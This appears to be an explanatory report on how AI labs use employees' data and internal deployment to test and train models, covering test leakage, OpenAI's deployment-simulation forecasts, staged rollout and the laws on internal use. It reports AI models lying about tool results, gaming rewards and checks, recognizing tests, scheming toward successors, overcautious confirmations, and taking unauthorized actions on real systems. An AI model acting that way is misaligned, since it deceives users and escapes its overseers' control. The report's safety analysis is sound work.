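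- The rejected attempt and the corrected version make a preference pair. Training then makes answers like the corrected one more likely than answers like the rejected one.
- The original problem can become a practice task. The model tries it many times, the engineer's tests score each attempt, and training reinforces whatever the successful attempts have in common.

Google described a system of the first kind in 2023. It trained a model on the comments its engineers leave when they review each other's code, paired with the changes programmers made in response. The model learned to suggest a code change for a new comment.

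A company needs permission to record a log before using it. A contract or workplace policy may give that permission without the company asking each person, and even employees who are asked may worry about refusing. European data protection authorities hold that employees can rarely consent freely to their employer's requests, because the employer has so much more power.

The company then has to filter the logs, since an engineer's screen may show passwords, customers' records or a colleague's message about an illness. This information is hard to remove because much of what makes a log useful, such as file names and details of the problem, looks very similar.

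An employee's acceptance of an answer is also an unreliable label for whether the answer was good, because people often accept an answer and quietly fix it afterward, as the support manager did with the wrong refund amount. For code, a company can get a better label by waiting a month and checking whether anyone had to undo the change.

AI companies publish little about how much of their own work they turn into tests and training data. OpenAI has said that the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models included information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The statement covers staff but doesn't give the amount of data they provided. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a research center that grades AI developers on openness, gave OpenAI a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

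### Meta and xAI

Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) summarizes an April 2026 Reuters report that Meta was installing software to record how its US employees use their computers. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in certain work applications and websites. It also takes occasional screenshots so that Meta's models can learn what a person was looking at when they clicked. Meta told employees in an internal memo that they could improve its models "simply by doing their daily work".

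Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes another memo, in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future where agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. An employee could reasonably read the memo as a request to help train their own replacement.

The program caused an internal backlash over privacy. Critics called it workplace surveillance under a different name, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*. In a statement carried by the website of WFMD, a Maryland radio station, a Meta spokesperson said that agents need real examples of how people click buttons and use menus. The spokesperson also said that Meta had safeguards for sensitive content and didn't use the data for anything else. Meta has confirmed that the program exists,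 but outsiders can't check how well the safeguards work.

Recording employees at work isn't in itself dogfooding, because they may be using a spreadsheet or a calendar rather than Meta's AI. The recordings show an agent how to operate such programs, but they show less about where the agent goes wrong than a log of an employee correcting it would. They also include the employees' wrong clicks and detours, so Meta still has to decide which recordings are worth imitating.

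Business Insider reported in July 2025 that more than 200 employees of Elon Musk's company xAI had taken part in Skippy, a project that recorded their faces to help the chatbot Grok interpret emotions. Mezha's *xAI Mask trained Grok on employees' faces* reports that the project began that April and that employees who help train Grok spent a week recording conversations with each other. In each 15- to 30-minute conversation, one person played a virtual assistant and the other a user.

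Some xAI employees were alarmed, and one asked, "Could my face be used to say something I never said?", according to Tangermann in *Leaked Documents Show xAI Employees Were Alarmed*. According to ITC.ua, xAI promised to keep the videos inside the company and use them only for training, but some people still didn't sign the consent form.

They had reason to be cautious. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the release form gave xAI a perpetual right to use, reproduce and distribute employees' faces and voices, and to license them to others, which is far more than a promise to keep recordings inside the company would allow. The Journal also reported that xAI planned to use the recordings for its AI companions, including one called Ani, and that a company lawyer told staff at an April 2025 meeting that they would need to submit the data.

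In early 2026, xAI offered employees $420 each for their tax returns to make Grok better at taxes before the April deadline. Two months later it still hadn't paid them, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026). The employee's consent alone may not be enough for this kind of data, since a joint return includes a spouse's income and often the names of children.

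Training Grok on these returns would mostly teach it about the taxes of technology company employees. Few of the returns are likely to come from farmers or pensioners, so the data shares the main weakness of internal testing.

### When the training data contain the test

Leakage occurs when a model's training data include the answers to a test. Suppose a company's test set has 200 internal tasks, and its model solves half of them. The company then trains the model on staff logs without noticing that they contain the solutions to 100 of the tasks. The model learns those solutions but doesn't get better at solving new problems.

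| | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks that are also in the logs | 50 | 90 |
| 100 tasks that are not in the logs | 50 | 50 |
| All 200 tasks | 100 (50%) | 140 (70%) |

The model still succeeds only half the time on new work. Its test score rises from 50% to 70% because the score is the average of 90% on the leaked tasks and 50% on the others, and the company may mistake this rise for evidence that the logs were a great success. The more of the test that leaks, the bigger the apparent improvement.

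Deleting the 100 matching sessions from the logs may not remove every copy of the solutions. If the engineer fixed the payroll program in March, any session that opened the same file in June shows the repaired code. The solution may also appear in a review comment, a chat message or another project that copied the file. A search for exact duplicates will miss many of these copies.

Splitting the data by both project and date before training is safer. For example, if the 200 tasks come from ten projects over a year, the company could train on logs from seven projects up to the end of June and test on tasks from the other three after that. Splitting by date keeps later logs, which may reveal earlier repairs, out of the training data. Splitting by project prevents the model from doing well merely because it has learned the oddities of one codebase.

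This separation leaves 30 tasks for the test and 70 for training, and the company can't use the other 100 for either. With 30 tasks and a success rate of about 50%, chance alone can easily move the score by 18 points in either direction. The company therefore has to keep collecting new tasks or accept that it can detect only large improvements.

How strictly a company should separate training data from test data depends on what it wants to predict. To predict how well the model will work on its own code next month, it can test on the same projects it trained on and separate the data only by date. To predict performance on customers' code, it also needs to keep the test projects out of the training data, because it won't have trained on most customers' code.

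OpenAI suspected that material from ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability, had leaked into the training data of its model Astra. The test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and Astra scored 100%. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

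noze takes the distance between 100% and 39% as a measure of how much the age of the flaws matters. It is probably too large to be a measure of leakage alone. The newer flaws may have been harder, and OpenAI scored the tests differently. On the public test, a model got full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts achieved full control, and partial credit for intermediate steps. For the newer flaws, OpenAI reported how often the model achieved full control. A fairer estimate of leakage would use old and new flaws of similar difficulty and the same scoring rule.

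People can cause leakage without putting any answers into the training data. If a team tries ten versions of a model on the same 30 tasks and keeps the best, that version's score will be partly luck. AI agents can also cause leakage. In one of OpenAI's tests, an agent has five hours to improve a small model and could cheat by training it on the test questions. Another model checks for this and gives any agent that does it a score of zero.

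Keeping test tasks unpublished protects them only as long as the company also keeps them out of its own logs. An internal test can leak into training data through those logs, and outsiders are even less likely to notice this than when a public test leaks through the web.

### Training a model to suit its makers

Keeping test data separate from training data prevents a model from memorizing the test, but the model can still learn its makers' preferences. Suppose 60% of a company's employees prefer short answers, while 65% of its customers prefer long ones. If the company trains a model on its employees' choices, the model may learn to give short answers nearly every time, because employees choose them more often than long ones. This would please 60% of employees but only 35% of customers. If the company then asks employees to compare the new model with the old one, they will probably say the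 new model is better.

Training can thus turn a modest majority into a nearly universal habit. Taste can also affect code. When Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, introduced its Composer model in October 2025, it said it tests the model on real requests from its own engineers and researchers. The test scores whether the model's answers are correct and whether they follow the code's existing conventions. Both qualities are useful to any programmer, but the requests come from people who build a code editor.

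The best numerical evidence on how closely a model fits the people who trained it comes from OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had about 40 contractors compare answers, and used their choices to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person will prefer. To see whether the model had learned only those contractors' tastes, OpenAI divided them into five groups, trained it on the choices of four and tested it on the fifth. It correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the others.

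A difference of 2.8 percentage points is small, but the difference between employees and customers is probably larger. OpenAI selected all the contractors partly for how well they agreed with its researchers and gave them the same instructions, so the groups were much more alike than a software company's staff and the public are.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues found a larger mismatch in 2023 when they compared how language models and Americans answered opinion polls. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than its earlier models did. This doesn't show how much of the difference came from the people giving feedback, because the models also differed in other ways.

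AI companies don't appear to have published an experiment that measures how closely training on employees' preferences fits a model to the company's own staff. A company could train two copies of a model, one on employees' preferences and the other on the same number of customers' preferences. New groups of employees and customers would then compare the copies without knowing which was which. If employees preferred the first copy 60% of the time and customers preferred it 45% of the time, the difference of 15 points would measure that fit.

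## Testing a new model on recorded customer use

A company can test a new model on requests that customers have already made, since it can't make its staff use the model the way customers do. OpenAI's version, called Deployment Simulation, takes old ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply.

### The method step by step

Suppose someone asked ChatGPT for a week of recipes, then asked what the ingredients would cost. To test a new model, OpenAI deletes the current model's answer to the second question and everything after it, then has the new model respond to what remains. The new model might estimate the cost, look up prices, or claim to have looked them up when it hasn't.

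Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Remove identifying details from recent conversations and pick user messages from them at random. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those in ChatGPT.
3. Have software search the replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
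4. Have another model check each reply for every listed kind of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, check real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

A random sample of customers' requests has the customers' operational profile, so OpenAI doesn't have to work that profile out. The checking model also reads every reply, so nobody has to notice a fault and report it. OpenAI left its own employees' chats out of the ChatGPT sample, which makes the method almost the opposite of dogfooding.

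Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three earlier models. They measured 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven involved harmful content, such as harassment or replies that feed a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's result.

### How accurate the forecasts were

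In 13 cases, a new model's real rate of disallowed content differed from its predecessor's by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which consists of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in only 7. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content. Every model scored zero for that on the difficult prompts, so the test couldn't show a change.

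The 92% is less useful than it sounds to someone deciding whether to release a model, because OpenAI could identify those 13 cases only after release, when it knew which rates had changed a lot. Across all 27 comparisons of disallowed content, the simulation was right in 20 (74%) and the usual test in 16 (59%). Most of the simulation's misses were harmless, since the real rate had changed by a factor of 1.3 or less in six of the seven, but it was wrong about sexual content at all three releases.

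Predicting the rate itself is harder. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might have been 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that, and some much worse:

| Misbehavior, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
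|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These forecasts were a fair test because nobody on the team looked at the real figures until the forecasts were final. But the team made the final forecasts after GPT-5.4 was released. It had registered a first set on March 6, 2026, then improved the simulation and replaced that set on April 20.

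Overall, the simulation didn't beat a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, though it did better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior. Among the 11 kinds whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it did better on 8. So the method is mainly useful for spotting large changes, such as the tripling of lies about tools, and a company that expects little to change could use last month's figures instead.

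The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. To find out why such forecasts failed, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations with customers. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't. They calculated that without that mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main reason was that they didn't generate replies with the same software that serves ChatGPT. AMD's engineers had a similar problem when they tested custom software that customers didn't have.

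OpenAI says it has since fixed this. When it repeated the check in July 2026 for the GPT-5.6 system card, the median mismatch was a factor of 1.2.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find faults nobody has thought of. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated search on a simulation of that model's release and concluded that it would have found the behavior beforehand. The old conversations contained no calculator hacking, but they did contain requests that led GPT-5.1 to do it. This is only one case, and the behavior was fairly common. The same kind of search might have caught ChatGPT's flattery in 2025, because a random sample would have included people asking for personal advice, but only if the software recognized flattery as a fault.

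### Whether models recognize the test

Models may behave better when they recognize a test, so Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary evaluations as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". It also labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of the mislabeled real conversations came from students with homework or people trying out the model.

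The researchers also read the model's reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested for good behavior. They found such signs in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of records from two groups of alignment tests. Tool errors are one trigger for this reasoning, according to a reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, and they occur in both real and simulated use.

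### From a count to a forecast

Suppose a company simulates 200,000 replies and the checking model flags 30 for inventing a tool's result. The forecast rate is then 15 per 100,000 replies. If the new model will write ten million replies a day, the company should expect about 1,500 of them to contain an invented result.

The count would have been a little different with another random sample. For a rare event, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, so the 95% range is:

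30 ± 1.96 × √30 ≈ 19 to 41 flagged replies, or about 10 to 20 per 100,000

This range accounts only for sampling error. Half of OpenAI's forecasts were off by a factor of more than 1.5, and an error that large here would put the real rate below 10 or above 22.5. The checking model also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags one good reply in 10,000, about 20 of the 30 flags are false alarms. OpenAI uses the same checking model before and after release, so these mistakes partly cancel out when it compares the two rates, but they still distort each rate.

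Now suppose the company also looks for replies that reveal a password, and finds none. It shouldn't forecast a rate of zero. Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count K and one reply to the total N:

forecast = (K + ½) / (N + 1) = 0.5 / 200,001 ≈ 0.25 per 100,000

That gives the company a usable number, but the highest rate that could plausibly produce no cases is more informative. If the real rate is p, the chance of seeing none in N replies is about exp(−Np). This falls to 5% when Np is 3, so:

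p ≈ 3 / 200,000 = 1.5 per 100,000

The company can therefore be fairly confident that the model will reveal fewer than 150 passwords a day, but that isn't enough if revealing even one would be a disaster.

OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause a rare fault and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, but a company would need some idea of which conversations those are.

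OpenAI has used the method on real releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it forecast that sexual content breaking its rules would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. It judged the rise too small to change the model's overall risk. There are two reasons to doubt these forecasts. OpenAI treated a change as real if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, so checking ten categories should produce about one false alarm. Sexual content is also the category where earlier simulations got the direction of change wrong every time, though OpenAI had since changed the software.

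OpenAI couldn't score its previous forecasts, for GPT-5.5, because those changes made the old and new figures impossible to compare. It said it would make such checks a priority. Keeping a copy of the old software and running it again after each release could make them possible.

### What old conversations leave out

The customer never sees the simulated reply, so the company doesn't learn what the customer would have said next. A new model might be so agreeable that people come to rely on it over several weeks, and no single reply would show this. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from the old model, and the conversation might have gone differently if the new model had written them. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but in early experiments this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

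People also give a better model harder tasks. This caused fairly small errors across the GPT-5 series, but those models resembled one another. A feature that lets ChatGPT book flights would have no past conversations to replay. Even without a new feature, rates of misbehavior often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, so the most recent conversations are probably the best to use.

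A replay may not reproduce conditions outside the recorded text. For example, the bug that erased Claude's reasoning after an idle hour would not have appeared in a replay unless the test had used Claude Code's own software and simulated the wait.

Agents are the hardest to test this way. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and websites that have since changed. The company can't let an untested model act on live systems either, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI instead has another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this with dogfooding records from about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex.

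They gave the model simulating the tools the record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. Then they showed a judge, also a model, one real and one simulated continuation of the same session. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had these resources, compared with 11.6% when it didn't. Random guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and acted as the judge, so a different judge might detect differences that GPT-5.4 misses.

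Privacy rules narrow the sample. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' programs that use its models. For example, the sample would not include a law firm's questions about an attached contract, sent from a business account.

Outside researchers can't get these conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with the 1.75 that Williams and colleagues reported for OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to tell common faults from rare ones, but the errors were about 37 times as large for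 the six kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents, such as claiming to have finished a task. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and in 3% of the sample the user only said hello.

### Shadow running, early testers and staged rollout

A company can also try a new model on requests as they arrive, with or without letting customers see the replies.

| Method | Source of requests | Who sees the new model's replies | What it adds | Main risk |
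|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Simulation | Past conversations | No customers | Rates of misbehavior before release | Exposure of private conversations |
| Shadow running | Live requests | No customers | Current requests and real servers | The same, and an agent might act by mistake |
| Early access | Chosen outsiders | Those outsiders | Work that staff don't do | Leaks, and harm to the testers |
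| Staged rollout | A small share of customers | Those customers | Customers' reactions | Harm to those customers |

In shadow running, the old system answers the customer while the new one answers the same request without the customer seeing the result. Tesla has done this with its driving software. In April 2019, Andrej Karpathy, then its director of AI, described a neural network that predicted whether a car in the next lane was about to cut in. Tesla ran the network in customers' cars without letting it control anything, and collected the cases it got wrong.

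Tesla could score those predictions easily because the other car either moved over within seconds or didn't. A chatbot's reply has no such outcome, so a person or another program still has to judge it. Shadow running would remove what was probably the largest source of error in OpenAI's forecasts, because the new model could run on the same software that serves customers. The developer could avoid doubling its computing bill by running the new model on only a sample of requests. At ten million requests a day, a 1% sample would give 100,000 replies. But a shadow agent mustn't actually send an email or delete a file, so its developer still has to simulate the tools.

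Early access gives the model to outsiders who know it is a preview. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and continued testing while they used it. Partners can try the model on their own systems and explain what went wrong, which a random customer rarely does. But they are likely to be large, skilled organizations, so, like the developer's own staff, they may be unusually good at getting good results from a model.

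Some outsiders check the tests instead of the model. In November, the nonprofit research lab Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's alignment evaluations capture behavior such as deception.

A staged rollout can show how ordinary customers react. If a fault harms one session in 10,000 and there are ten million sessions a day, a full release harms 1,000 people on the first day, while a release to 1% of customers harms about ten. Ten may be too few for anyone to notice, so the company has to wait long enough for reports to build up. The longer trials Anthropic promised after Claude Code's faults are meant to allow that time.

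The company also has to measure the right thing, since the small group of users who first got ChatGPT's flattering update seemed to like it. OpenAI did pause a limited rollout to staff in 2026, of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts that the model had failed in ways the evaluations hadn't covered. OpenAI turned the failures into new evaluations and added monitoring, then let a limited group use the model again.

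## Risks of using a model internally before release, and rules on it

A supporter of dogfooding could call OpenAI's paused rollout of its long-task model a success, since few people had the model and OpenAI could withdraw it. A critic could reply that OpenAI had given the model real work before knowing how it would behave. They disagree mostly about what an unreleased model can access inside a company and how much damage it could do there.

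### How an unreleased model differs from a public one

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, warn that internal use could be riskier than anything companies have released so far. They wrote the paper for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior. They call parts of the paper speculative because companies disclose little about the models they use internally.

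They argue that a company has less reason to test a model thoroughly before using it internally than before releasing it, because its reputation and sales are less at stake. Before a release, it is likely to test the model in several rounds, have experts attack it and collect feedback from many kinds of user. A company that hasn't tested a model doesn't know which safeguards the model needs. By dogfooding it, the company discovers what the model can do, and learns about safety and security problems only after something has failed. By then, its employees may depend on the model for their daily work.

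Models used internally may have weaker safeguards than public ones. AI companies do some of their research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Developers normally train their public models to refuse harmful requests, but that training can get in the way of research. For example, researchers testing whether a model knows how to make a dangerous chemical need it to answer. If someone builds an internal tool on a helpful-only model, anyone who can open the tool can get answers that the company considers too dangerous for customers. Even if the model has no harmful goals of its own, it could be misused by anyone with access, including an intruder with an employee's password.

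A helpful-only model is also a poor substitute for the public build. It never refuses, so staff who use it won't notice if the public build refuses to answer a nurse's legitimate question about overdoses. In the detection formula, dᵢ is zero for that fault.

Internal models also usually have more access to a company's systems. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a company may let an internal system read its private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. A customer's chatbot can't do any of this on the company's servers.

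Some employees can also rewrite the instructions that a model receives before each request. Stix and colleagues suggest that an employee could do this to make a model always act in that employee's interest. They cite reports from early 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 had instructions to ignore sources that mentioned Elon Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Outsiders could notice that change because Grok 3 was a public product, but they would be unable to notice a similar change to an internal model.

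Teams may also train their own variants of a model, which colleagues then reuse without checking them. A company could test one model carefully and, three months later, be using a dozen untested variants of it.

Stix and colleagues worry most about developers using a model for research on the next one. The model might be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. If a scheming model helped write its successor's training code, it might influence the successor, and each generation could be harder for people to understand than the last. A model without hidden goals might also harm its successor by mistake, for example by writing a faulty data filter that discards the wrong examples. Engineers normally review such code, but models may come to write it faster than anyone can read it.

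### When it makes sense for staff to go first

Someone has to be the first to use a new model for real work, and employees are usually a better choice than customers. There are fewer of them, the company can withdraw the model quickly, and the people who can fix it can see a full record of what it did.

Suppose a fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, and staff run 50,000 sessions before release, encountering it about five times. If they report one occurrence in ten, the detection formula gives about a 39% chance of at least one report. If nobody reports the fault and the company releases the model, customers running ten million sessions a day will encounter it 1,000 times on the first day. On average, internal use therefore exposes staff to five failures and prevents about 390 among customers that day. Internal use is worthwhile unless an internal failure does about 80 times as much harm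 as a customer's.

A wrong total in a spreadsheet used inside the company will almost never be 80 times as harmful as a customer's bad answer. But if an agent can change training code or copy the company's models, one failure could easily be that harmful. Some of these failures also can't happen outside the company. A customer's chatbot can't damage the next training run, so when an internal agent does, internal use has created the danger as well as revealed it.

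A company can keep most of the benefit of internal use by letting staff use a new model for ordinary work first and giving the model access to sensitive systems later. Stix and colleagues recommend a similar approach, with different levels of access for different employees. They also recommend a permanent team to supervise internal use and a separate board to oversee decisions about it.

Internal use can also make a company safer. Since developing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes, the isolated computing environments where it trains and tests models. A company that withheld a capable model from its staff until release would lose that help just when attackers were about to get similar models.

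### What companies disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents that happened in tests rather than in employees' work. On July 30, the company had reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were running in a third party's test environment without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks, and a configuration error had left them with internet access.

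The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic thinks the models may have interpreted evidence to the contrary in a way that fitted the instructions. They were also willing to take harmful actions on the real internet to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had noticed both tendencies in earlier models.

On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

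Tests of hacking ability are unusually likely to go wrong in this way because evaluators remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, give it obstacles that reward persistence, and run the tests many thousands of times. An employee doesn't do any of this when asking the same model to tidy up a report.

In April, Anthropic began a company-wide security effort, partly because its staff were using so many autonomous agents that its usual access controls and monitoring were no longer adequate. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It was already searching the records of its internal coding agents for misbehavior. Anthropic concedes that it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those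 run by third parties.

This doesn't mean that staff use is safe. Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other kinds of internal agent only in the summer, so it could easily have missed earlier misbehavior by an agent doing financial work, for example. And OpenAI's long-task model did fail when staff used it.

Developers find some faults even earlier, during training. In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to its answers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises where the model had learned these habits, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

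### Checks before and during internal use

Anthropic runs a 24-hour alignment review, and OpenAI runs a blocking alignment evaluation, before employees get access to a model. These checks partly meet a 2025 recommendation by Stix and colleagues that companies test for scheming before internal use.

Companies also test whether a model could speed up AI research, which helps them judge how much harm it could do internally. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all committed to such tests in safety policies published in 2025. Anthropic's policy set a threshold at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher" at the company. However, companies usually publish the results in documents about released models, while the models they use for research are often newer. METR found in early 2026 that the best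 internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

A company can still restrict and monitor a model after giving staff access to it. For its most autonomous internal agents, Anthropic uses either sandboxes or software that screens their actions. Software also reviews changes to the company's infrastructure code before they take effect. These measures can stop harmful actions that a later search of records could only detect. In August, Anthropic was still building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

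The companies chose most of these checks themselves, and can usually drop them. Some duties, however, come from the law.

### What California and New York require

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Kwon and Casper analyzed both laws in January 2026, before any later amendments, and found their rules on internal use nearly identical. Both define deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a company doesn't have to publish a transparency report on a model that only its staff use. But the laws give large developers of frontier models four other duties:

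- They must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- They must review these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
- They must send regulators a confidential summary of the assessments every quarter.
- When they report a serious safety incident, they must state whether it was associated with internal use.

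New York also requires these developers to register and to renew every two years, so its regulators know which companies to watch. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a concern. Companies must also give these employees an anonymous way to report. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

Neither law specifies how many users, how much time or how much reliance on the model's work makes internal use "extensive", so a company has to decide for itself when the duty begins. For example, it might have to judge whether the term covers fifty engineers trying a model for a week, or a single team leaving it running unattended for three months.

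Internal models also change more often than public ones. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company can treat each change as too small to disclose, because both laws let it set its own criteria. The quarterly summaries don't fully solve this problem, because a company could start using a model internally just after sending one summary and release it six weeks later, well before the next is due.

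Regulators can't easily check the summaries either, because they receive the company's conclusions without the test results and logs behind them, and neither law gives them an independent way to verify those conclusions. When a company releases a model, regulators can compare its account with users' complaints and researchers' studies. They have no such outside evidence about an internal model unless an employee comes forward or something goes badly wrong.

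### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The EU AI Act is unclear about whether it covers internal use, so lawyers have to infer the answer from its definitions. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service in the EU, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use". The Act would therefore seem to cover an internal coding agent that a lab in San Francisco gave to its engineers in Dublin.

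Whether the Act covers the model inside the agent is a separate question. It applies to general-purpose models only once a company has placed them on the market. That may not require selling them, because recital 97, an explanatory note at the start of the Act, treats a model as on the market once its developer has built it into a system and put that system into service. A model needs tools and access to be useful to staff, so Kwon and Casper conclude that most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies would be covered. Pistillo, who also co-wrote the Apollo paper, finds this reasoning persuasive but calls the question open.

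A company could rely on several exemptions, including one in Recital 97 for a model used for "purely internal processes", provided that these aren't essential for supplying a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only summarizes staff meetings might qualify. A company would have more trouble arguing that using a model to write the code for its next public model was inessential to its products.

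The Act also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets "scientific" by analogy with the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes research under controlled conditions, with less than one tonne of a substance a year, from research meant to develop a product. On this reading, the exemption could cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study it in isolation, but it wouldn't cover a general-purpose model that staff use to improve the company's next product.

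Research and testing before a system goes into service also appear to fall outside the Act. A company then has to decide when testing has ended, which is hard because dogfooding always involves both testing and use. If 20 engineers try a model on their real work to see how well it does, they are doing both at the same time.

The EU's code of practice adds more detailed duties for companies that have signed it. They must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and must consider its ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. But they set their own levels of acceptable risk, and they must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. If recital 97 does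 treat such a model as on the market, however, the company might have to submit the detailed report as well.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of internal use | Explicit | Explicit, for models with some connection to New York | Likely for many models that staff in the EU use, but disputed |
| Regular information for regulators | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | General safety framework; detailed report when a model goes on the market |
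| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Required of the code's signatories throughout a model's life |
| Main uncertainty | Meaning of "extensively" | Meaning of "extensively" | Scope of the exemptions for research and internal processes |

Regulators of some other dangerous technologies see much more. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site, and that drug companies must submit trial plans before testing begins. Anthropic has voluntarily moved in this direction by working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes making such evaluators compulsory for all frontier companies. He would also require a risk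 assessment each time a company begins using a new frontier model internally, and would let the government block that use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

### The advantage of keeping a model inside

A lab can gain a lot by using a model before its competitors can. In a post that Liberty quotes, Thibault Sottiaux called the unreleased Astra probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage. He said productivity had risen so much that the team moved some of its plans forward by six months, from the middle of 2027 to OpenAI's next developer conference.

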